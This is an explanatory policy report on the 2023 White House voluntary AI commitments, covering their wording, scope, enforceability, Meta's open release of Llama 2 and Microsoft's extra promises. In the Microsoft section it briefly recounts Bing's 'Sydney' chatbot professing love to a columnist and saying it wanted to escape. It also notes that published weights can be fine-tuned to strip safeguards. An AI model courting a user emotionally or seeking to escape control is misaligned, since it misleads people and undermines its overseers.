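# Why Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Inflection and others signed the same AI pledges in 2023

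## What did the companies promise in 2023, and how were they chosen?

On 21 July 2023, seven American technology companies agreed at the White House to eight voluntary promises about how they would build and release artificial intelligence. The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises, known as the White House commitments, are not law, and no regulator enforces them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

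The signing came less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to the general public. Competitors were rushing to release their own systems, and Congress had barely begun to debate rules.

The signatories ran very different businesses. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and sold OpenAI's models. Amazon rented out computing power. Inflection was a startup with one chatbot, and Meta had released its newest language model for download three days before the ceremony. Some of the later signatories were sceptical of talk about extreme danger from AI. They all accepted the same text, even though common rules would help or hurt each of them differently.

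### The eight promises

The pledges use some technical terms. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The White House regarded weights as the most sensitive part of an AI system, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best models of its time.

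The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, each company promised to:

1. Red-team its models, with its own staff and with outsiders, for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and governments, and set up or join a forum for doing so.
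3. Guard the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, for instance through bounties.
5. Give people ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as a watermark.
6. Publish reports on what its significant new models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for.
7. Give priority to research on social harms, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
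8. Build advanced AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

A scope clause limits any promise about particular models to those more powerful overall than any model released at the time, so the commitments were mostly about frontier models that did not exist yet. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Ee and O'Brien counted the announcement among the most explicit White House calls for ways to manage such systems.

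Accounts from the time differ on how much the promises required the companies to change. A White House official told reporters that the promises would in some cases change the status quo at the companies, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, a reprint of a New York Times report, cited experts who thought the companies' practices already reflected the promises. It also called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator". *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, described the package as formalising and expanding some things the major firms were already doing, and as obliging them to report risks such as bias but not to remove them. These differences matter for the question of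 motive because a company needs less reason to make a promise that requires little change.

### The signatories

The last column of the table covers open weights, which means publishing a model's weights for others to download. Many people loosely call this open source. A company that does this cannot take the model back, so any rule about controlling weights affects it differently from other companies.

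| Company | Signed | Main AI business in 2023 | Weights published by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 21 July 2023 | Cloud computing, with access to its own and other firms' models | Not of Titan, its main model family |
| Anthropic | 21 July 2023 | The Claude models and chatbot | No |
| Google | 21 July 2023 | Search, the Bard chatbot, cloud services | Only of older or smaller models |
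| Inflection | 21 July 2023 | Pi, a personal chatbot | No |
| Meta | 21 July 2023 | Social media and advertising; the Llama models | Yes, including Llama 2 |
| Microsoft | 21 July 2023 | OpenAI's models, through its cloud and its own products | Only of small research models |
| OpenAI | 21 July 2023 | ChatGPT and paid access to GPT-4 | Only of older or smaller models |
| Adobe | 12 September 2023 | Firefly, an image generator inside design software | Not of Firefly |
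| Cohere | 12 September 2023 | Language models for businesses | Not of its main models |
| IBM | 12 September 2023 | The watsonx platform for businesses | Not of its Granite language models |
| Nvidia | 12 September 2023 | Chips for training and running AI | Yes, of some models |
| Palantir | 12 September 2023 | Data analysis software for governments and firms | No |
| Salesforce | 12 September 2023 | AI features in customer-management software | Yes, of smaller models |
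| Scale AI | 12 September 2023 | Training data and model testing | No |
| Stability AI | 12 September 2023 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator | Yes |
| Apple | 26 July 2024 | AI features inside its devices | Only of research models |

On the eve of the first signing, officials would not confirm that any other companies would join, but one told reporters "we welcome them choosing" to, according to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed less than eight weeks later. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials described the promises as a bridge to government action, with an executive order already in preparation. Most of the second-round firms sold software, chips or data services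 to other organisations.

### How four companies became seven

The White House was talking to AI companies by April 2023. That month its chief cyber adviser, Anne Neuberger, met executives from several firms, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and urged them to consider watermarking, according to FedScoop.

On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met four chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in. The White House readout (2023) lists three topics of discussion: openness about AI systems, the ability to "evaluate, verify, and validate" them, and their security against attack. These correspond fairly closely to the July text's three headings of trust, safety and security. Officials seem to have already had the outline of the commitments at the May meeting, which only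 four companies attended.

Amazon and Inflection were also absent that day, but people noticed Meta's absence more. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited*, pointed out that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said "A.I." more than 20 times in his opening presentation on an earnings call the week before. An administration official told CNN that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". This explanation is plausible for Meta, which had no chatbot on the market then. It fits Anthropic's invitation less well, because Anthropic did not open a public website for Claude until July. Perhaps leading in the field mattered more than having a consumer product.

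By 21 July, Meta, Amazon and Inflection had joined the original four companies. The White House's fact sheet of that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), does not explain whether the three asked to join or officials approached them, and neither do the Bloomberg and New York Times reports. TTNews carried Bloomberg's phrase "months of behind-the-scenes lobbying", which does not make clear who was lobbying whom. There are signs that both sides took initiative. The administration consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments. The companies requested a meeting on cybersecurity threats to follow up the one in May, and the White House hosted it.

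The scope clause gives examples of models then at the frontier: GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Claude 2 from Anthropic, PaLM 2 from Google and Titan from Amazon. Anthropic released Claude 2 only on 11 July, so someone was still editing the list within ten days of the ceremony. The list includes a model from Amazon but none from Meta or Inflection. That might mean that Amazon entered the talks earlier than the other two, or only that the drafters did not rank Meta's and Inflection's models with the rest.

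What officials wanted is better documented, and speed was a large part of it. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien (2023), quoted the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, on the president's instruction: "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden thought the government had been late to deal with the harms of social media and did not want a repeat. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the effort across the government, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, an announcement by his later employer, Common Sense Media. Voluntary promises needed no vote in Congress, and the administration could build on them. Biden did so in October 2023 by signing an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make leading developers share safety test results.

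Officials acknowledged the method's limits. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), an Associated Press interviewer asked Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, which commitments had been harder to get. She named none, but said that market realities limit how far individual companies can go and that government had to do its part. Her answer suggests that officials settled for commitments that competing firms could all accept.

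The choice of negotiating partners also drew criticism. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders belonged in the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, argued that established firms like such agreements because they expect the rules to favour them, while newcomers have no say. His argument fits Google or Microsoft better than Inflection, a newcomer that took part in the negotiations.

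### Microsoft's paper and the Frontier Model Forum

A Microsoft paper dated 19 July, two days before the signing, lists fourteen commitments, several of which went further than the common text (Microsoft, 2023). In the second, Microsoft promised to take part in a forum of leading developers that would work out standards for testing AI systems. The detailed version, which does not mention Meta, Amazon or Inflection, begins "Microsoft, together with Alphabet, Anthropic, and OpenAI, each commit" to safe development (Alphabet is Google's parent company). The four would work with the White House to find or create the forum, and would report to it on their progress at the end of 2023.

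These are the same four companies from the May meeting. With its clumsy "each commit", the passage reads as if the four had agreed on it together and Microsoft had then pasted it into its own document. Microsoft also grouped its promises under evaluation, security and trustworthiness, and the first heading repeats the "evaluation, verification, and validation" of the May readout almost word for word. Most likely, the White House talked with these four for a time, perhaps with each company preparing its own paper, and the common text for seven came later. This is an inference from one document. The four may instead have been planning an industry body on their own, which Microsoft mentioned in passing, though the promised report to the White House makes that less likely.

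On 26 July, five days after the signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which would support safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and others. In Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the founders welcomed other organisations that were developing frontier models. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, members had to develop and deploy frontier models as the Forum defined them, and show a strong commitment to their safety. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as an emerging trade organisation and perhaps "the first true A.I. lobby". It could be both a safety body and a lobby, since a group that writes safety standards also influences what lawmakers later require.

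The second commitment obliged all seven companies to set up or join such a forum, and four of them had one ready within the week. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024. If the four-company reading is correct, Meta, Amazon and Inflection signed terms that their competitors probably did more to shape. Their signatures show that they found the text acceptable, which is weaker evidence of what they wanted than writing it would be.

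### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said

The statements of the Forum's other founders are a useful baseline for comparison with the companies whose signatures are harder to explain. OpenAI called the process "an important step in advancing meaningful and effective AI governance". Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said the commitments added concrete practices to policymakers' discussion of possible laws for "highly capable AI systems". The company also promised more research on how to test models for dangerous capabilities. These statements are close to the frontier-risk framing, the view that policy should centre on severe dangers from the most capable future models, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Under that framing, OpenAI is bound to be an important voice because it makes such models.

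Google's emphasis was different. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, spoke in a statement to FedScoop of "a milestone in bringing the industry together to ensure that AI helps everyone" and linked the promises to work by the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly wealthy countries. TTNews reported that he also pointed to the AI already in popular Google products such as Search and Maps. Anthropic's emphasis was closer to OpenAI's. Its version of the Forum announcement lists safety research as the first aim, to promote responsible development of frontier models and minimise their risks. None of the three companies mentioned a commercial reason for signing.

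### What can count as evidence of a motive

A company's stated motive is the reason it gave for signing, and an inferred motive is the reason others deduce from its interests or conduct. Stated motives are easy to find but hard to trust, because a company that signs a safety pledge wants to sound responsible. They also vary with the audience. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, said in 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* that being "at the table" let his company put ethics and safety at the forefront, but he was speaking on a podcast whose listeners worry about AI safety. Inferred motives are easier to believe but less specific. The New York Times report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser gave two for the whole group, to forestall or shape regulation and to look thoughtful about a new technology, but these would fit almost any company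 that signed almost any pledge. The wording of the commitments shows what all the signatories were willing to accept, but little about what any one of them wanted. Later conduct is harder to fake, but by then the managers, the market or the government may have changed, and a company can break a promise it once meant or keep one for new reasons. Later pledges allow a better comparison, because the same company accepted some and refused others, but the terms and the political pressure differed each time. The White House published the names of the companies that signed but no list of any that declined, so nobody can compare the signatories with firms that refused the same offer.

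## How could one text suit companies with opposite strategies?

The White House published only the final commitments, so outsiders cannot tell from drafts which company asked for which words. Careful readers can still see which business each phrase left unrestricted. A few qualifiers, such as "unreleased" and "audio or visual", probably made the text much more acceptable to companies that agreed on little else.

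### Models that did not exist yet

The scope clause in the White House text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. The clause therefore excluded every model the seven companies had already released.

Five of the eight promises, on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, were precise but covered few models. The other three applied to a whole company, whatever models it had, but they were hard to break because companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, "prioritize" research on social harms and "support" work on problems such as cancer.

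The promise to set up or join a forum is an exception, because it is definite and applied at once. But the text allows "a forum or mechanism", so Amazon, Meta and Inflection did not have to join their competitors' Frontier Model Forum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the public record of all sixteen signatories and credited each with keeping this promise because it belonged to a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute.

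In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the announcement line by line. One of them, Tim Fist, pointed out that the promises did not cover new models that only matched GPT-4, and probably did not cover specialised systems either. The narrow scope made sense, he explained, because the seven signatories included most of the companies with the skill and computing power to build frontier models, whereas far too many firms could build specialised systems for the White House to sign them all up.

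The word "current" could mean the frontier of July 2023 or the frontier on the day of each release. Under the first reading, the clause covers more models every year and soon includes almost any new model from a large developer. Under the second, a company that stays just behind the leader never has any obligations under the five promises. The list of named models favours the first reading, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine seems to have read it that way in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, which describes the promises as covering the next generation of models. The second reading would have suited Meta and Inflection best, since the clause names none of their models.

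"Overall" is also hard to apply, because the text contains no benchmark or threshold of computing power. A company whose model was better than GPT-4 at programming but worse at everything else could decide for itself whether the clause applied. But the clause was public, so people could argue about it. In August 2026 leading AI companies accepted a new voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and the administration does not plan to publish which models it covers, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

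### Weights, watermarks and reports

The third promise had to suit companies that kept their model weights secret, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Meta, which gave its weights away. It covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights. For models in scope, a company must treat such weights as core intellectual property, restrict them to staff who need them, watch for disloyal insiders and store them securely. OpenAI and Anthropic already had a commercial reason to do this. Fist noted that training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars and that a thief could carry it off as a file. Meta could accept the same words because the duty ends once a company publishes its weights. The promise's stated purpose, to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", also does not cover a release that the company approves.

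The White House fact sheet adds that weights should be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". But a company decides what it intends, and it can consider a risk and release the weights anyway. Paul Scharre, an executive vice president of CNAS, called the line "a gaping hole", because anyone who downloads the weights can strip out the safeguards. He wrote that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 model appeared online within a day of the release. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the companies had reached no consensus on releasing weights, because Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the others were reluctant to do so, some citing the danger of misuse.

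The detailed watermarking promise covers "audio or visual" content but not text, so it left little to do for Anthropic and Inflection, whose chatbots mainly wrote text. The fact sheet says more broadly that users will know "when content is AI generated", which may be why Axios reported that the pledge covered text too. Ee and O'Brien acknowledged that watermarking text is technically difficult, and could not tell whether that or politics explained the omission of text. Caleb Withers, also at CNAS, called the omission a missed opportunity, though he conceded that paraphrasing can defeat a text watermark.

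The watermarking promise has smaller exemptions too. It covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its watermark, and the watermark doesn't have to identify the user. The default voices of AI assistants are also exempt, which was convenient for Amazon and Google because both sold voice assistants.

The companies kept control of the most sensitive part of their public reports. They must publish their safety evaluations for significant new models in scope, but findings about dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". A company could accept that whether it worried about handing instructions to terrorists or about embarrassment. Companies also don't have to eliminate the risks they report.

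### What the text leaves out

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on the day of the signing that his company supported a licensing regime for the most powerful models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023). The common text includes no such regime and does not require an outside body to approve a model before its release.

The pledges also don't name an auditor. Companies must use "independent domain experts" for red-teaming, but each company picks its own. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, by the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Miller, pointed out the lack of detail about outside oversight on the day they were announced. Fist wanted companies to have some way to prove that they had done enough, since a security measure that exists on paper can be far from adequate.

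The commitments contain no rule connecting test results to the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien asked whether senior managers must see the red team's findings before they decide, and whether outsiders would test the final model or an earlier version that might still change. The text settles neither point. The companies made the commitments "immediately", but the text sets no deadlines.

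The text also sets no penalty for breaking the promises. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that the government would "use every lever" to enforce them and that it also needed legislation (Michigan Public, 2023).

The promises last only until regulation on the same issues arrives. A company that wanted a law could present them as a step towards one, while a company that did not could argue that they made a law less urgent. Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the promises would help or block regulation. The text does not specify whether federal, state or foreign regulations count, or whether a weaker law would release the companies from a stronger promise. It also sets no end date, and Wang and colleagues noted that the commitments survived when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

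### Could consumer law supply the missing penalty?

Some lawyers thought companies could already be penalised for breaking the pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, from another law firm, makes the fullest case. Senior people from each company had publicly affirmed the promises at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had also posted commitments or described their safety programmes on their own websites. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, such as Privacy Shield, which governed transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. State authorities have almost the same powers.

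On this argument, vague wording is only a partial defence. The agency judges the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so a company cannot rely on qualifiers that only a contract lawyer would notice. This could matter for watermarking, where the fact sheet gave a broader impression than the detailed text. But the White House wrote the fact sheet, and a company would surely answer that it had promised only what was in the text it agreed to.

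Deception law also has limits. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A promise is material if it affects what consumers choose. A claim about privacy could easily do so, but it is much harder to show that anyone picked a chatbot because its maker had promised the president to protect its model weights. In a 2024 post, FTC staff warned AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made". The post concerns promises to customers, and its examples are mostly about their data, although the quoted wording sounds broad enough to cover promises made at a White House ceremony.

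Kelley Drye conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested the theory less than the number of cases suggests. In VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School called the commitments unenforceable and wanted Congress to act.

Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. After a change of administration, the agency set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. It concluded that the complaint had shown no violation and that the order would burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). That case did not involve a broken pledge, and the FTC is still scrutinizing AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News'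 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency declined to comment further, so it is not known whether the 2023 promises play any part.

The most likely legal case would be against a company that released a model the commitments clearly covered, skipped outside testing and told customers on its website that it followed the commitments. A case over a failure to "prioritize" research would have almost no chance. The legal threat was therefore greatest for companies that advertised the pledge to their customers, and each company could decide how much to advertise it.

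### Llama 2 and a stronger open model

A deception case requires a broken promise. Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use three days before it signed the July text, and the release shows how much a company could do without breaking a promise. The table compares Llama 2 with a hypothetical model stronger than GPT-4, whose developer also signed the text and wants to publish the weights.

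| Promise | Duty for Llama 2 | Duty for the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | None, because it was below the frontier | Tests by staff and outsiders before release |
| 2. Sharing information | Applies to Meta as a company, and publication does not breach it | The same |
| 3. Guarding weights | None, because the weights were public and the model was below the frontier | Strict security until publication, then none |
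| 4. Rewards for finding flaws | None, because it was below the frontier | A bounty, contest or prize |
| 5. Watermarks | None, because it was below the frontier and produced text | A watermark or similar label, if it makes sound or images |
| 6. Public reports | None, because it was below the frontier | A report on tests, limits and suitable uses |
| 7. Research on social harms | Applies to Meta as a company, and publication does not breach it | The same |
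| 8. Help with large problems | Applies to Meta as a company, and publication does not breach it | The same |

By Meta's own figures, Llama 2 was well below the frontier. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, reported that it scored 68.9 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, against 86.4 for GPT-4 and 78.3 for the largest version of PaLM 2. On HumanEval, a programming test, Llama 2 scored 29.9 and GPT-4 scored 67.0. The researchers acknowledged "a large gap" between Llama 2 and both competitors. The promises on testing and reporting would not have covered Llama 2 anyway, because they concern new releases and it was already public when Meta signed.

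Meta did some of these things though it had no duty to. It red-teamed the models, published a long paper on their performance and limitations, and held back one of the four sizes because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently. Holding back a model for lack of testing goes beyond what the commitments require. The promise to protect unreleased weights is also narrow. It did not require Meta to guard the weights of the model it held back, because that model was weaker than GPT-4.

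Most of the promises apply to the imagined model. Suppose outside experts find that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company had to look for this, because the first promise lists biological, chemical and radiological risks. It must guard the weights while it decides whether to release them, and on release it must report on its safety tests, though it may withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. It may still put the weights online, because it intends the release and has considered the risks.

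The introduction gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before they introduce them to the public. The next sentence explains this duty as testing models, having outsiders test them, assessing the risks and publishing the results. A company that does all four has met the duty, whatever the results are. The first sentence is the best textual objection, but it might seem to forbid the release only if read alone.

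Several of the duties are less effective once a model's weights are published. Fist explained that someone with the weights can use fine-tuning, a short round of further training, to restore behaviour the developer had suppressed. A user running a private copy may also be able to remove a watermark. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS researchers, saw a problem with rewarding people who report flaws in open models. Each user has to patch a separate copy, whereas the owner of a closed model can fix a flaw for everybody at once, and a careless report may mainly help attackers.

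### The September wording

Most of the eight companies that signed in September had no model close to GPT-4. Under the July clause, a firm such as Cohere could have kept releasing better models without having to test any of them, as long as none surpassed the leading models. The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models that are more powerful overall than the signer's own "current most advanced model".

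The September clause binds companies behind the frontier more tightly than the July one. Cohere's next flagship model would be in scope even if it were much weaker than GPT-4. The two clauses would have covered nearly the same models for OpenAI, whose best model was at the frontier, but they would have differed greatly for Meta. A Meta model better than Llama 2 but worse than GPT-4 would be in scope under the September clause but not the July one. The September document does not extend its clause to the first seven companies, so an established developer may have had fewer obligations for a mid-range model than a smaller newcomer did.

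The September clause is the looser of the two when a company has not released its strongest model. It compares a new model with the best that the company has "produced", not the best that anyone has released. The company could therefore release a weaker model and stay out of scope, even if that model beat everything on the market.

Along with the tighter clause, the September text added qualifications. Its introduction states that companies' responsibilities depend on their roles. Red-teamers need to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and both red-teaming and information sharing must be consistent with privacy law and contracts. These additions suit firms that sell to other businesses, because their contracts may forbid them to share what they learn about a client's system. The additions are less helpful for companies that built few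 models of their own, and Wang and colleagues questioned whether it made sense for such companies to promise better security for model weights.

### What the vagueness cost

Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, thought that voluntary promises might be the strongest step available in the United States, because Congress was divided and a law forcing companies to disclose information could fail in court. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech. Voluntary disclosure avoids this problem, and Nonnecke expected the resulting documents to give the FTC evidence. She admitted that the companies had financial reasons to write flattering reports.

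Morar and Trivedi (2023) were more doubtful. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, they argued that the promises might mean little without reporting, audits and consequences. Later evidence supports their doubt. Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no questions and had two graders answer each one for all sixteen companies. The graders initially agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or about 76%, whereas two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Unclear wording was a main cause of the disagreement, though patchy company documents also contributed, and the researchers came to question whether promises this general are meaningful.

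Wang and colleagues also proposed writing separate promises for different kinds of company, to get agreement with less vagueness. A cloud seller and a publisher of open weights could then each have accepted something precise. The drawbacks for the White House would have been a messier announcement and a public record of what each company had declined to promise.

Some parts of the text were less vague. A signatory with a new frontier model had to test it with outside help, guard the weights before release and publish a report, and a court or a journalist could check at least some of that. The companies mostly agreed on these matters already. They disagreed most on whether a company should ever publish the weights of a dangerous model, and the text has no rule on that. The signatures are therefore no evidence that Meta accepted a limit on open release or that OpenAI and Anthropic were content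 without one.

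## Why did Microsoft promise more than the White House asked?

Microsoft published its own list of fourteen promises alongside the common text, so it left more evidence of what it wanted than most other signatories did. On the day of the signing, its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* that the company was endorsing all the White House commitments and "independently committing to several others". Even if officials requested such lists, Microsoft chose what to include in its own.

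### A business built on OpenAI's models

Microsoft invested in OpenAI, which developed its models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft then licensed the models for Bing, Azure, Office and Windows, according to Lokmat Times, which carried an agency summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Businesses could rent the models through Azure, and the public could use GPT-4 in Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine.

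Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). At the time the public knew only part of the terms. Fortune (2023) reported, based on documents about the deal, that OpenAI would in effect hand control to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid Microsoft's capital and more. Jeremy Kahn, one of the reporters, wrote that OpenAI was "lending the company to Microsoft" for a period that depended on how fast OpenAI made money.

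More figures came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft went to trial. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the expected return on the $13 billion investment was $92 billion, about seven times as much. According to California Insider, the target would rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year. The Next Web attributes the $92 billion figure to Smith, who announced the safety promises six months after the memo. GeekWire reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive, confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

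Only a few Microsoft teams could see the code and weights of the OpenAI models on which this return depended, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Nadella also worried about depending on OpenAI. In an email that Musk's lawyers showed the jury, he feared that Microsoft could end up like IBM, which had lost its lead in computing after using Microsoft's software in its machines.

The partnership had already publicly embarrassed Microsoft. In February 2023 the New York Times ran a front-page conversation in which Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and said it wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI "raced to reassure the public". By the White House ceremony five months later, Microsoft knew that customers and politicians would hold it responsible for how another company's model behaved.

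### The fourteen commitments

The table sets Microsoft's promises beside the nearest part of the common text.

| | Microsoft's promise | Nearest promise in the common text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-team its systems, using testers from outside the product team for high-risk ones | Red-teaming, for frontier models only |
| 2 | Join a forum to develop standards for safety tests | Sharing information through a forum |
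| 3 | Label AI-generated images and sound | Watermarks |
| 4 | Follow the government's AI Risk Management Framework and confirm this to customers | None |
| 5 | Plan for safety before training a highly capable model, and put "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure | None |
| 6 | Protect AI systems from attack, including by encrypting weights | Guarding weights, and rewards for finding flaws |
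| 7 | Exchange information about serious threats | Sharing information |
| 8 | Support a licensing regime for highly capable models | None |
| 9 | Support know-your-customer rules for AI services | None |
| 10 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document what systems can and cannot do | Public reports |
| 11 | Give academic researchers more access to models | Research on social harms, in part |
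| 12 | Explore joining a pilot of a national AI research resource | None |
| 13 | Publish a yearly report on how it governs AI | None, since the common text asks for reports on individual models |
| 14 | Support a public registry of high-risk AI systems | None |

Seven of Microsoft's fourteen promises have no real counterpart in what the White House asked for. In three of those, on licensing, customer checks and the registry, Microsoft promised only to "support the development of" something the government would have to create. It could keep these promises by arguing for a law, even if Congress never passed one. They are good evidence of the policy Microsoft wanted to be seen to favour, but they required little of the company.

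The fourth and thirteenth promises required Microsoft to do work regardless of what the government did. Microsoft promised to apply the Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), throughout the company and to confirm this in contracts with customers. This was probably not very expensive, because Microsoft had helped develop the framework and considered its own internal standard "closely aligned" with it.

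Microsoft also proposed that the government make the framework a condition of some of its AI purchases. Federal agencies buying AI for critical decisions would buy only from suppliers that had declared they met a minimum standard. The idea is reasonable, since the government already uses self-declared compliance to raise its suppliers' cybersecurity standards. It would also have given Microsoft an advantage in bidding for federal contracts, because the company had already promised to make such declarations.

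Microsoft promised a yearly transparency report that would describe how it governs AI and include case studies. Under the pledges all the companies signed, a company that sells other companies' models might never have to write a report. Under its own promise, Microsoft would report either way, though it could choose the case studies.

The registry would be a public website run by the federal government. People could look up a high-risk AI system and read, in non-technical language, where an organisation was using it and what the organisation had done to protect safety and rights. Microsoft cited Amsterdam's Algorithm Register as a model. Entries would describe whole systems as organisations used them, so those organisations, many of them Microsoft's customers, would do much of the work. Microsoft offered to share the finished templates with them.

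### Licences for models and data centres

The licensing proposal was the most ambitious of the additions. Microsoft had set it out in a white paper on 25 May 2023, before the White House announced the pledges. Smith later argued at a conference in Britain that a powerful model should pass a safety review and get a licence, "just like an aeroplane, a bus, and an automobile", according to City A.M.'s *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*.

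Under the July proposal, a new regulator would first decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft wanted to exempt existing models and require licences only for the few that were very advanced or improved on the state of the art. The threshold could depend on the computing power used in training or on what a model could do. Microsoft expected a capability test to stay useful for longer, presumably because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

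A company above the threshold would have to tell the regulator about large training runs in advance. It would then look for dangerous capabilities and have its own staff and outside experts test the model at several points before release. How widely it could release the model would depend on the risks that remained and on how well users and regulators could handle them. The common text does not link release to test results in this way.

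The second part of the proposal was to license data centres. Microsoft argued that regulators could not enforce rules on models without also supervising the places where companies train and run them. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. If AI ran something like a power grid, the operator would also need a way to step in and stop it.

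Microsoft borrowed the know-your-customer duty from banks, which must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions. It expanded the idea into "KY3C", under which companies should know their cloud, their customers and their content. For sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with a customer would have to know who was using the model, whether that company was the cloud operator, the model's developer or the maker of an application. The content rule would require labels on AI-generated material such as video and sound.

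The "know your cloud" rule matters most for Microsoft's commercial interest. In *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) told a Senate subcommittee on 12 September that developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". A startup training a model above the threshold would need its own licence and would have to rent computers from a licensed operator. The operator might check the startup's licence and report the training run to the regulator. Microsoft would be regulated as an operator, but it would also gain customers because of the law.

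The scheme is hard to apply to open-weight models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot know who runs the model or confine it to licensed data centres. Smith listed the effect on open-source models among the consequences that needed deep thought. He wanted open-source work to continue, but he did not explain how it could do so under the scheme. Microsoft had some interest in the answer because it offered Llama 2 on Azure, with a content filter on by default.

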